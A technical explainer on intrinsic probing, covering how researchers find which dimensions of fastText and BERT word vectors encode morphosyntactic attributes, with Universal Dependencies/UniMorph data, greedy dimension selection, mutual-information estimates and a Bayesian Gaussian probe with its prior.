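# Bayesian Intrinsic Probing: Selecting the Dimensions of Word Representations That Encode Grammar

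## Finding the dimensions of a word vector that carry grammar

A language model turns each word it processes into a list of numbers. A simple classifier can often recover grammatical facts from that list, such as that "walked" is in the past tense. Intrinsic probing is a technique for finding which of those numbers the classifier needs.

The list of numbers is the word's representation, a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates. fastText, which predates the era of large language models, stores one fixed vector of 300 numbers for each word form. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes the vector from the whole sentence, so "make" has different vectors in "I make" and "they make". In the standard version of BERT, $d$ is 768. Researchers call a single coordinate either a dimension or a neuron.

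The grammatical properties studied are morphosyntactic attributes, such as number, tense, case and gender. Each attribute has a small set of values, such as singular and plural for number in English. The English verb "has", for example, is third person, singular and present tense. A probe is a classifier that takes a word's vector as input and predicts the value of one attribute. The researcher freezes the language model, collects vectors for words that annotators have already labeled with these values, and trains only the probe.

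Most probing work shows only that a probe can extract information from a vector. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) called this extrinsic probing in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. In intrinsic probing, researchers also study how the vector encodes the information, whether in a handful of dimensions or spread thinly across hundreds.

Extracting grammatical information from a model's vectors reveals rather little about the model, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and no computation can add information about grammar that its input lacked. If, as they assume, no two contexts produce the same vector, no information is lost either. The vectors then hold as much information as the raw sentence. A sufficiently powerful probe could find in BERT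 whatever a sufficiently good parser could find in the text, so the remaining question is what form the information takes.

The answer to the extrinsic question is also nearly always yes in practice. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, using text in six languages. Linear probes predicted a word's inflection with accuracy above 0.9 at most depths in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, and around 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish. Accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 lower on a control task that gave each word form a random label, so the probes did more than memorise words. If inflection can be predicted almost everywhere, another positive result adds little, and it is more interesting to ask which dimensions encode it.

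### The labelled words

The labels come from Universal Dependencies (UD), a community project that annotates collections of sentences, or treebanks, in many languages under one scheme. The scheme gives each word its dictionary form, part of speech, standardised morphological features and syntactic relations (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020, *Universal Dependencies v2*). The probing studies of 2020 and 2022 both used version 2.1, released in November 2017. According to the project's *Download UD treebanks*, that release has 102 treebanks in 60 languages, and the November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages. The next release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), has 2.3 million sentences and 37.4 million tokens.

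UniMorph, a second project, takes tables of inflected forms from Wiktionary and labels each form, outside any sentence, using a schema with at least 212 values across 23 attributes. The probing studies take words in context from UD and the names of attributes and values from UniMorph, so they must translate between the two.

McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues (2018), in *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology*, wrote a converter from UD labels to UniMorph labels. It starts from a list of 140 correspondences between individual values and then applies corrections specific to each language. The Spanish verb form "mandaba", which can mean "I commanded" or "he commanded", shows why the list alone is not enough. UD marks the word in a given sentence as third person with the tense "imperfect". UniMorph has two entries for the form, one per person, and treats the imperfect as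 a combination of past tense and imperfective aspect. To test the converter, McCarthy and colleagues measured how often the converted label appeared in UniMorph's tables for words that occur in both resources. The corrections raised that share from 42% to 90% in English and from 12% to 64% in Latin.

Some of the remaining gap comes from errors and from annotators' differing habits. The Spanish treebank labels "vas" ("you go") as feminine plural because it ends like a feminine plural noun. The adjective "refrescante" has the same form in both genders, but annotators marked it masculine in a Portuguese phrase and gave it no gender in the phrase's Spanish translation. A probe learns whatever distinction the annotators drew, so these inconsistencies matter for any claim that two languages encode an attribute in the same neurons. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) later added 67 languages and a tool that automatically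 checks the tables against UD treebanks.

The conversion and the filtering also determine which attributes researchers can probe. McCarthy and colleagues discard the gender of German nouns because UniMorph does not record it, which is probably why the 2020 study probes German only for number and case. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also dropped any value with fewer than 100 distinct word forms in the training, validation or test portion of a treebank. That removed definiteness in Portuguese, where only articles mark it, and the Spanish future tense, which is rare in the treebank. They trained each probe on the training portion, chose dimensions on the validation portion and reported scores on the test portion. This separation matters because a search over thousands of candidate subsets will always find some that score well by luck.

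### Choosing k dimensions out of d

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues state the search for the relevant neurons as an optimisation problem, which they call dimension selection. Let $C$ be a subset of the $d$ dimensions and $h_C$ the shorter vector that keeps only the coordinates in $C$. For a chosen size $k$, the task is to find

$$C^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\; |C| = k} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right).$$

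Here $v^{(n)}$ is the correct value for the $n$-th held-out word, and $p_{\theta_C}$ is the probability that a probe with parameters $\theta_C$ assigns to it after reading only the dimensions in $C$. The sum is the held-out log-likelihood. It is high when the probe gives high probability to the right answers on words outside its training data. (The 2020 paper lets $C$ have at most $k$ members. The version with exactly $k$ comes from Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*.)

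The parameters $\theta_C$ have a subscript because, in general, each subset $C$ needs its own parameters and therefore its own trained probe. BERT has 294,528 possible pairs of dimensions, about $10^{79}$ subsets of size 50, and $2^{768}$ subsets of all sizes together, which is far too many to try. Picking the best subset is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

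The usual workaround is greedy search, which scores every dimension by itself and keeps the best one. It then scores every pair that includes that dimension, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one dimension at a time until there are $k$. The procedure never revisits a choice, so it can miss good combinations. Suppose a noun is plural exactly when dimensions 12 and 40 have the same sign, and each sign is equally common. Neither dimension alone helps predict whether the noun is plural, so greedy search would not favor either one in its first step, even though the two together predict it perfectly.

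Greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if adding a dimension never lowers the score and each new dimension adds less the more dimensions one already has (a property called submodularity). Das and Kempe, in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011), proved a weaker guarantee for linear regression when submodularity holds only approximately, and *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) extended the same reasoning to faster variants of the search. These results do not transfer directly to probes, because a probe may overfit to an extra dimension, which can lower its held-out log-likelihood. Greedy search returns a good subset, but others may be as good or better.

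Greedy search is still expensive. For BERT the first pick takes 768 trained probes, the second takes 767, and so on down to 719 for the fiftieth, which makes

$$768 + 767 + \dots + 719 = 37{,}175$$

probes. Stańczak and colleagues print 37,893 for the same calculation, which is the total for 51 picks, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round up to 38,400, or 50 times 768. On any of these counts the bill covers one attribute in one language. The 2022 study looked at 29 combinations of language and attribute, so retraining throughout would have meant more than a million probes. On an ordinary graphics card, Stańczak and colleagues report, the experiment for English number took multiple hours with retraining and a few minutes or even seconds with probes that share one set of parameters across all subsets.

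So the search needs a probe that a researcher can train once on all dimensions and then evaluate on any subset with almost no computation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call this a decomposable probe.

### Measuring what a subset tells

Log-likelihoods are hard to compare between attributes, so both studies convert them into a share of the uncertainty that the dimensions remove. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about an attribute's value before anyone looks at the vector:

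$$\mathrm{H}(V) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

A feature with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. English tense comes very close, with 940 present and 981 past forms in the 2020 study's test data. English number has 7,266 singular words and 1,364 plural ones. Because 84% of the words are singular, number is less uncertain, and its entropy is about 0.63 bits.

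Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces that uncertainty, $\mathrm{MI}(V; h_C) = \mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}(V \mid h_C)$. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides it by $\mathrm{H}(V)$, so that 0 means the dimensions carry no information about $V$ and 1 means they determine it. If 0.25 bits of uncertainty remain for both tense and number, the NMI is 0.75 for tense but only 0.60 for number, because number had less uncertainty to begin with.

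The difficulty is the term $\mathrm{H}(V \mid h_C)$, which depends on the true probabilities $p(v \mid h_C)$. Nobody knows those. What a researcher has is the probe's own probabilities, $q(v \mid h_C)$, and their average cost in bits on held-out words, the cross-entropy. As Pimentel and colleagues show, it splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(v \mid h_C)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{H}(V \mid h_C) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{p(v \mid h_C)}{q(v \mid h_C)}\right].$$

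The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It measures how wrong the probe is, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from $\mathrm{H}(V)$ gives a number that is at most the true mutual information. Apart from sampling error in a finite test set, a bad probe can only understate how much information the dimensions hold. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex, since it gives the tightest bound. Because the cross-entropy is the negative held-out log-likelihood divided by the number of words, the subset chosen by the optimisation above also has the highest estimated mutual information.

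The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information cannot. Suppose two probes each predict a balanced attribute correctly 80% of the time. The first always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.8, which matches its accuracy, so its cross-entropy is 0.72 bits and its NMI is 0.28. The second always assigns its prediction a probability of 0.99. Each mistake then adds a loss of 6.6 bits, which raises its cross-entropy to 1.34 bits and lowers its NMI to −0.34. For the same reason, the estimate can fall when adding dimensions, even though extra dimensions never remove information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report, for any set of dimensions, the highest estimate among its subsets.

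The argument that BERT's vectors lose nothing about the sentence also applies to a single coordinate if numerical precision is unlimited, since one real number can in principle differ for every context. In that idealised case, every dimension might contain all the information about the sentence. In practice, dimension selection finds the dimensions from which a given kind of probe can predict the attribute with the available data, and a different kind of probe may lead to different ones.

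Accuracy, the more familiar measure, is misleading when one value is much more common than the others. A probe that always predicts "singular" gets 84% on English number. In the 2020 study, the probe's accuracy on Latin, averaged over attributes, was slightly over 65% with both fastText and BERT, but always guessing the most common value also scores 65% on average. The NMI was roughly zero. The vectors may still encode Latin grammar. The Latin treebank had fewer than 5,000 training words for number, compared with more than 68,000 in English, and because the NMI is a lower bound, the vectors could contain a good deal of information that the probe failed to find.

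### Ranking neurons by the weights of one probe

Before 2020 the standard practice avoided the subset search altogether. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a single linear probe on all neurons and read their importance off its weights. The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each neuron one weight per value, and its training minimises

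$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n} \log P_\theta\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)}\right) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to zero, so a few specialised neurons stand out. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps groups of correlated neurons together. Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons for one value by the absolute size of their weights. For a whole attribute, they pool the top neurons for each value that together hold a small percentage of the total weight. They then raise the percentage step by step, adding newly included neurons to the end of the ranking. This method requires training one probe instead of 37,175.

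They tested the rankings on recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, an architecture that transformers have since replaced. For English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, the probe reached 93.5% with all neurons. When they kept only the top tenth and set the rest to zero, the same probe scored 69.8%; with only the bottom tenth, it scored 15.8%. Most of this 54-point gap came from reusing weights that the probe had learned with all the neurons present. When they trained a new probe on each group, the top tenth reached 89.1% and the bottom tenth 80.6%, a gap of 8.5 points. Scoring a subset by zeroing out the other dimensions takes little compute, but here it badly understated how much information each subset contained.

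Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that ranking neurons by their weights is unreliable, because weights are affected by correlation between neurons, the neurons' variance, and regularisation. They did not test this in the paper, but each factor could plausibly distort the ranking.

If a neuron would get a weight of 1.0 by itself and an exact copy of it is added, the $\lambda_2$ penalty makes the probe split the weight into 0.5 and 0.5. A less informative neuron with a weight of 0.6 then outranks both. Scale also distorts a ranking by weight. If a neuron's activations are multiplied by 100, a weight one hundredth the size gives identical predictions, but the neuron drops down the list. Activations do differ this much in real models. Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation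 of Deep NLP Models* (2021) relays the advice to rescale every neuron to a common mean and variance first, which corrects for scale but not for correlation between neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues say that regularisation directly controls the ranking. Their part-of-speech probe scored 94.0% with no penalty and 93.4% with the one they chose, so accuracy does little to narrow the choice of penalty. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, XLNet and ELMo in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They found choosing the penalties by hand "cumbersome and error-prone", so they automated it with a score that rises with the accuracy gap between top and bottom neurons under zeroing-out and falls with any loss in overall accuracy. This makes the choice reproducible, but it also tunes the ranking to do well on a kind of test that retraining had shown to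 give exaggerated results.

Linear-weight ranking is simple and still in use. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) selects neurons in Llama and Gemma models with a linear probe under a $\lambda_1$-type penalty, and finds them spread over many layers with a concentration in the last. Experiments are needed to tell whether such rankings are worse than the alternatives, and a ranking has to be judged separately from the classifier that scores it, as Antverg and Belinkov argued in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021).

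### Probes that model the vector

Logistic regression is a discriminative probe, which models $p(v \mid h)$, the probability of a value given the vector, but not how likely each vector is. This makes it poorly suited to handling missing dimensions. Predicting from $h_C$ alone would require averaging the probe's predictions over the plausible values of the missing coordinates, and a discriminative probe doesn't model which values are plausible. Replacing the missing coordinates with zeros is often a poor guess.

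A generative probe turns the problem around. It models $p(h \mid v)$, that is, what the vectors of singular words look like and what the vectors of plural words look like, together with how common each value is. Bayes' rule then gives the prediction:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} p(h \mid v')\,p(v')}.$$

The probe's distribution over whole vectors implies a distribution over any subset of their dimensions, which is found by integrating out the rest. That integral is hard for most distributions, but for a multivariate Gaussian it only requires deleting the dropped dimensions' entries from the mean and covariance. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built their decomposable probe on this property. Such a generative probe is much harder to model than a discriminative one, because it has to describe how singular and plural vectors are each distributed in up to 768 dimensions,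 rather than just find the boundary between them. Wherever that description is wrong, the bound on mutual information may loosen.

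## The Gaussian probe of 2020, trained once and read on any subset

The probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues summarises the vectors for each grammatical value by their average and spread. For English number, it has one summary for singular words and one for plural words. To classify a new word, it computes how probable the word's vector would be among singular words and among plural words, then adjusts for singular words being more common. The summaries cover all 768 dimensions of a BERT vector, but a researcher who wants to test only ten can ignore the entries for the other 758.

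### One Gaussian per value

The probe models each word as the outcome of two random draws. The first draw picks a value $v$, such as plural, with probability $p(v)$. The second picks the vector $h$ from a Gaussian distribution that belongs to that value:

$$p(h, v) = p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v),$$

$$\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v) = |2\pi\Sigma_v|^{-1/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_v(h)\right), \qquad q_v(h) = (h-\mu_v)^\top \Sigma_v^{-1}(h-\mu_v).$$

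Here $\mu_v$ is the mean vector for the value, with $d$ entries. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ has the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions off it. The quantity $q_v(h)$ is the squared distance between the vector and the mean, measured in standard deviations and corrected for correlation. The determinant $|2\pi\Sigma_v|$ lowers the density for a value whose vectors are widely spread, because the same total probability covers more space.

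The probabilities $p(v)$ form a categorical distribution, with one number per value. In the English training data, 55,978 words are singular and 12,599 are plural, so $p(\text{singular})$ is about 0.82. Bayes' rule combines $p(v)$ with the Gaussian densities to give $p(v \mid h)$. This requires a sum over values, but the sum is short. Even case, the attribute with the most values in UniMorph, has only 32, and most languages use a fraction of them.

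Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose the Gaussian partly because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and in that sense assumes the least beyond those two quantities. This is a reason to start with a Gaussian when nothing else is known about the vectors, but according to the paper, the vectors probably aren't Gaussian.

The model is large for a probe. Each value requires $d$ parameters for the mean and $d(d+1)/2$ for the symmetric covariance matrix, for a total of 45,450 with fastText and 296,064 with BERT. A linear probe on BERT has 769 parameters per value. Finnish case has ten values in the study, so its Gaussian probe on BERT has almost three million parameters.

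### Reading off a subset

To use only the dimensions in a subset $C$, the probe needs the distribution of $h_C$ for each value. For a Gaussian, integrating out the missing coordinates leaves

$$p(h_C \mid v) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,CC}\right),$$

where $\mu_{v,C}$ keeps the entries of the mean that belong to $C$, and $\Sigma_{v,CC}$ keeps the rows and columns of the covariance matrix that belong to $C$. Suppose a value has the three-dimensional Gaussian

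$$\mu = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 \\ -0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 2.0 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & -0.3 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For $C = \{1, 3\}$, striking out the second entry, row and column leaves

$$\mu_C = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 \\ 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{CC} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

These are the exact parameters for dimensions 1 and 3 under the model. The categorical probabilities stay the same, and Bayes' rule gives $p(v \mid h_C)$ as before.

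The density formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, and one has to delete the rows and columns of the missing coordinates before inverting. Deleting them from the inverse would instead give the distribution of $h_C$ when the missing coordinates have known, fixed values. Zeroing out the missing coordinates, as Dalvi and colleagues did, has a similar flaw, because it treats them as observed zeros rather than as unknown.

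### Curved boundaries

Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. The reason for the name is visible in the log odds between two values:

$$\log\frac{p(v_1 \mid h)}{p(v_2 \mid h)} = \log\frac{p(v_1)}{p(v_2)} - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_1|}{|\Sigma_2|} - \frac{1}{2}\,q_1(h) + \frac{1}{2}\,q_2(h).$$

The probe switches its prediction where the log odds cross zero. Both $q_1$ and $q_2$ are quadratic in $h$, so in two dimensions the boundary is a conic section: an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or, in special cases, straight lines. If the two values had the same covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would cancel and the boundary would be a single straight line, like that of a linear probe.

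Curved boundaries help even with one dimension. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0 for both singular and plural words, with a variance of 1 for singular words and 4 for plural words, and the two are equally common. The probe then predicts "singular" for activations between −1.36 and 1.36 and "plural" outside that range. A linear probe can place only one threshold on that neuron, so it cannot separate the middle from both ends.

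With two dimensions, the correlation between neurons can carry the information. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and variance 1 for both singular and plural words, and the two values are again equally common. The neurons have a correlation of +0.9 in singular words and −0.9 in plural words. Either neuron alone has the same Gaussian distribution for both values, so the probe assigns each value a probability of 0.5 whatever the activation, and the NMI is exactly 0.

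For the pair, the means and variances cancel and only the correlation remains:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{singular} \mid h)}{p(\text{plural} \mid h)} = \frac{2 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2}\,h_1 h_2 \approx 9.5\,h_1 h_2.$$

The probe predicts "singular" when the two activations have the same sign and "plural" when the signs differ. It is right for 86% of words, and the NMI of the pair is about 0.61.

Logistic regression cannot learn to use these two neurons, however much data it has. Each value's distribution stays the same if every activation changes sign, so a weight vector $w$ and its opposite $-w$ fit the data equally well. Because the training loss is convex, their average, which is zero, fits at least as well as either. The best linear probe therefore gives both neurons zero weight, and ranking neurons by their weights would put this pair last.

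### Searching with the probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues combine the probe with greedy search:

1. Compute $p(v)$, $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ for every value from the training words, using all $d$ dimensions. Start with an empty set $C$.
2. For each dimension $j$ outside $C$, cut the entries for $C \cup \{j\}$ out of every mean and covariance matrix. Use Bayes' rule to compute the log-probability of the correct value for each validation word, and add these up.
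3. Add the dimension with the highest total to $C$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $C$ has 50 dimensions.
5. Measure accuracy and mutual information on the test words.

One run of the search yields nested subsets of every size from 1 to 50 dimensions. The search continues even when the best remaining dimension lowers the log-likelihood, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that continuing still added dimensions that raised accuracy.

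The Gaussian form also clarifies what a candidate dimension has to offer. The density of the enlarged subset factors into two parts,

$$p(h_{C \cup \{j\}} \mid v) = p(h_C \mid v)\; p(h_j \mid h_C, v),$$

and the second part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean and variance

$$m = \mu_j + \Sigma_{jC}\,\Sigma_{CC}^{-1}(h_C - \mu_C), \qquad s^2 = \Sigma_{jj} - \Sigma_{jC}\,\Sigma_{CC}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{Cj},$$

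where every mean and covariance is the one for value $v$. So a new dimension improves the prediction only insofar as its activation, given the dimensions already in $C$, is distributed differently for different values. Suppose dimension $j$ is a copy of a chosen neuron plus a little random noise that is the same for all values. Once the chosen neuron is known, $j$ has the same distribution for every value, and the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The search would pass over it.

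Greedy search can still miss a pair like the two neurons whose correlation is +0.9 in singular words and −0.9 in plural words, because neither is informative alone. If one were already in $C$, the other would score well, because given $h_1 = 1$, its expected activation is 0.9 in singular words and −0.9 in plural words, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. But the scores don't favour adding either one first, and the search stops after 50 of 768 dimensions.

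The greedy search causes this failure, since the probe itself represents the pair perfectly. Scoring all 294,528 pairs of BERT dimensions would take about eight times as many evaluations as the 37,175 in a full greedy search, but each would need little computation because it involves only two dimensions. The Gaussian probe thus makes an exhaustive search for pairs practical, although that search would not help find groups of three or more dimensions that are informative only together.

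### What an evaluation costs

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that their model yields a probe for any subset in constant time, or $O(1)$. This is the time it takes to look up the parameters, which already exist. Applying the probe to a subset of $k$ dimensions takes more work, because it requires computing the determinant of a $k \times k$ matrix for each value and solving a system of $k$ linear equations for each word and value to get $q_v(h)$.

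The standard method factors each covariance matrix once, which takes at most about $k^3/3$ operations, and reuses the factors for every word at about $k^2/2$ multiplications each. With $k = 50$, that is 1,250 multiplications per word and value. For English number, which has 8,568 validation words and two values, evaluating the equations on all 37,175 subsets in the greedy search takes roughly $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, well within reach of an ordinary graphics card. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass over the training data and less than a tenth as much arithmetic, with no gradient descent.

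The measured times are consistent with this. All experiments in the 2020 paper took 2 days, 18 hours and 42 minutes on one Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014. They covered about 150 combinations of language and attribute, each with both fastText and BERT, so each search averaged about 13 minutes.

### Why the probe needs a prior

Maximum likelihood would set $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ to the mean and covariance matrix of the vectors for training words with value $v$. When a value has too few words, this estimation problem can be ill-posed (Srivastava, Gupta and Frigyik, 2007, *Bayesian Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*).

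For example, the 2020 study has 177 training words for Irish plural. After subtracting their average, 177 vectors can vary in at most 176 independent directions, so at least 592 of the 768 directions in BERT's space show no variation. The covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so the density is undefined.

Even frequent values can have this problem in fastText, which gives every occurrence of a word form the same vector. A value close to the study's minimum of 100 distinct forms therefore has only about 100 different vectors in 300 dimensions.

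Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a prior, a probability distribution over $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ that expresses what seems plausible before looking at the data. (It is separate from the probabilities $p(v)$, which statisticians also call a prior.) They use the Gaussian-inverse-Wishart distribution:

$$p(\mu_v, \Sigma_v) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_v \,\Big|\, \mu_0, \tfrac{1}{k_0}\Sigma_v\right) \times \mathrm{IW}(\Sigma_v \mid \Lambda_0, \nu_0),$$

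$$\mathrm{IW}(\Sigma \mid \Lambda, \nu) \;\propto\; |\Sigma|^{-(\nu+d+1)/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma^{-1})\right).$$

The inverse-Wishart part is a distribution over covariance matrices. The prior has four settings, or hyperparameters:

| Setting | Role | Choice in the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_0$ | where the prior centres the mean | the empirical mean |
| $k_0$ | how many observations that guess is worth | 0.01 |
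| $\Lambda_0$ | the spread the prior expects | the empirical covariance with all off-diagonal entries set to zero |
| $\nu_0$ | how strongly the prior holds to that spread | $d + 2$ |

The mean of an inverse-Wishart distribution is $\Lambda/(\nu - d - 1)$, so setting $\nu_0 = d+2$ makes the prior mean of the covariance matrix equal to $\Lambda_0$. This is also the smallest whole-number value of $\nu_0$ for which the mean exists.

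The prior is conjugate, which means that the distribution after seeing the data, the posterior, has the same form with updated settings. For $N_v$ training words with average vector $\bar h$, the updates are

$$k_n = k_0 + N_v, \qquad \nu_n = \nu_0 + N_v, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{k_0\mu_0 + N_v\bar h}{k_0 + N_v},$$

$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + S + \frac{k_0 N_v}{k_0 + N_v}(\bar h - \mu_0)(\bar h - \mu_0)^\top, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N_v}(h^{(i)} - \bar h)(h^{(i)} - \bar h)^\top.$$

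The matrix $S$ is the sum of the training words' squared deviations from their average. Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, explains that a conjugate prior acts like a set of imaginary data points added to the real ones. Here those points have little effect. With 100 words, $\mu_0$ contributes one part in ten thousand to the fitted mean, and $\Lambda_0$ contributes about as much as one extra word. But $\Lambda_0$ has a positive entry for every dimension, so $\Lambda_n$ is always invertible.

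The settings come from earlier work on clustering. In *Bayesian Regularization for Normal Mixture Estimation and Model-Based Clustering*, Fraley and Raftery wanted a prior weak enough not to change sound estimates but strong enough to prevent singular ones. They describe their prior as equivalent to "a small fraction of one observation". The documentation of their clustering software, hosted by Quantargo, gives the same defaults for the mean, 0.01 and the average of the data.

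This prior is strong enough to make the computation possible but too weak to give good estimates. Suppose each BERT dimension has a variance of 1 in Irish plural words. The fitted variance is then only $1/1{,}717$ along the 592 or more directions in which the training data do not vary. A new plural word that deviates by an ordinary amount in one of those directions lies 41 fitted standard deviations from the mean, so the probe treats it as almost impossible for a plural.

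This problem mostly doesn't arise with small subsets. A hundred different vectors will normally vary in every direction of a 50-dimensional space, so maximum likelihood would usually give an invertible matrix for every subset in the greedy search. But the prior is essential when the probe uses the whole vector.

### The most probable parameters

The probe is Bayesian in a limited sense. A fully Bayesian probe would average its predictions over all plausible means and covariance matrices, giving each the weight it has in the posterior. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead use one setting, the single most probable one, known as the posterior mode or maximum a posteriori estimate:

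$$\mu_v^\star = \mu_n, \qquad \Sigma_v^\star = \frac{\Lambda_n}{\nu_n + d + 2}.$$

They found the mode sufficient for their purposes and left the full version to future work. But the posterior mode of a covariance matrix tends to be too small. Minka gives a one-dimensional example with five data points and an uninformative prior. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is 1, while the posterior peaks at 5/8. The posterior has a long tail of large variances, so its peak is well below its mean.

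The gap grows with the number of dimensions. With $\nu_0 = d+2$, the denominator of $\Sigma_v^\star$ is $N_v + 2d + 4$. The diagonal of $\Lambda_n$ is close to $N_v + 1$ times the empirical variances, because $S$ contributes $N_v$ times those variances and $\Lambda_0$ adds roughly one more. The mode therefore multiplies every variance by about

$$\frac{N_v + 1}{N_v + 2d + 4}.$$

Arabic voice shows how much this can matter. The training data have 898 passive words and 16,039 active ones. Putting these counts into the formula gives the following factors:

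| Dimensions used to fit the Gaussian | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This calculation is based on the published equations, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues do not report it. It would not apply to an implementation that rescales the covariance matrix. The paper does not specify whether the prior's empirical mean and covariance are computed for each value separately or over all words together. With counts this large, the choice hardly changes the factors unless the values differ greatly in spread.

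When the probe is trained once and read on a subset, the subset's parameters are exact given the full model but differ from those the same procedure would produce on the subset alone. In the calculation above, a Gaussian fitted to ten dimensions has nearly the right variances for both values. A Gaussian fitted to all 768 and then cut down to the same ten keeps the factor of 0.37 for passive words, because extracting a submatrix does not change its entries. Maximum likelihood avoids this inconsistency because its estimate of the covariance of two neurons does not depend on how many others are measured.

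Suppose ten dimensions contain no information about voice, so that active and passive words have the same distribution, and the fit is perfect apart from the two factors, 0.37 and 0.91. The passive Gaussian is then too narrow, and distance from the mean counts as evidence in the probe. The density ratio is 93 to 1 in favour of "passive" for a vector at the mean, but 35 to 1 in favour of "active" for one at a typical distance. On all 768 dimensions, the odds against "passive" at a typical distance reach about $10^{118}$ to 1.

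Accuracy would barely change, because most Arabic verbs in the data are active anyway. But the log-likelihood, which guides the search, would fall sharply, since the probe would be confidently wrong on every passive word. The distortion is much milder where both values are common. For English number, the factors are 0.89 for plural and 0.97 for singular. Yet *Flexible vs QDA trainer*, a working note on the 2020 probe and its successor, shows strongly negative estimates for English number on the full vector and attributes such estimates to dimensions that are far from Gaussian. Shrunken variances may add to the overconfidence that Stańczak and colleagues later measured on large subsets, but they are unlikely to be the main cause in English.

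Using the posterior mean of the covariance matrix as the estimate would remove the shrinkage with no downside. This mean is $\Lambda_n/(\nu_n - d - 1)$, and with $\nu_0 = d + 2$ the denominator is $N_v + 1$. Because the denominator no longer depends on the number of dimensions, the variances are close to their empirical values, and a Gaussian restricted to ten dimensions matches one fitted to those ten.

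Full Bayesian inference goes a step further and also accounts for uncertainty about the parameters. Averaging the Gaussian density over the posterior gives a multivariate Student's t-distribution,

$$p(h \mid v, \text{data}) = t_{N_v+3}\!\left(h \,\Big|\, \mu_n,\; \frac{k_n + 1}{k_n (N_v + 3)}\,\Lambda_n\right),$$

where $N_v + 3$ is the number of degrees of freedom. The t-distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Far from the mean, its log-density falls with the logarithm of the distance instead of the distance squared, so one unusual vector cannot produce such extreme odds. It also shares the property that made the Gaussian attractive, because the distribution of any subset again follows from deleting entries of the mean and the matrix. A fully Bayesian probe would be just as decomposable, and its degrees of freedom would be the same for every subset.

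Minka's experiments suggest that such a probe would classify better when words are scarce. He drew training data from two Gaussian classes with different means and randomly chosen covariances, then used each of several methods to classify 50,000 new points. He repeated this for 20 choices of the covariances. The t-distribution made the fewest errors, followed by a Gaussian with its variance enlarged to reflect the uncertainty, and then by one with the usual unbiased variance estimate. The advantage over maximum likelihood was largest with many dimensions and small classes of unequal size. Arabic voice fits that description, with 18 times as many active words as passive ones.

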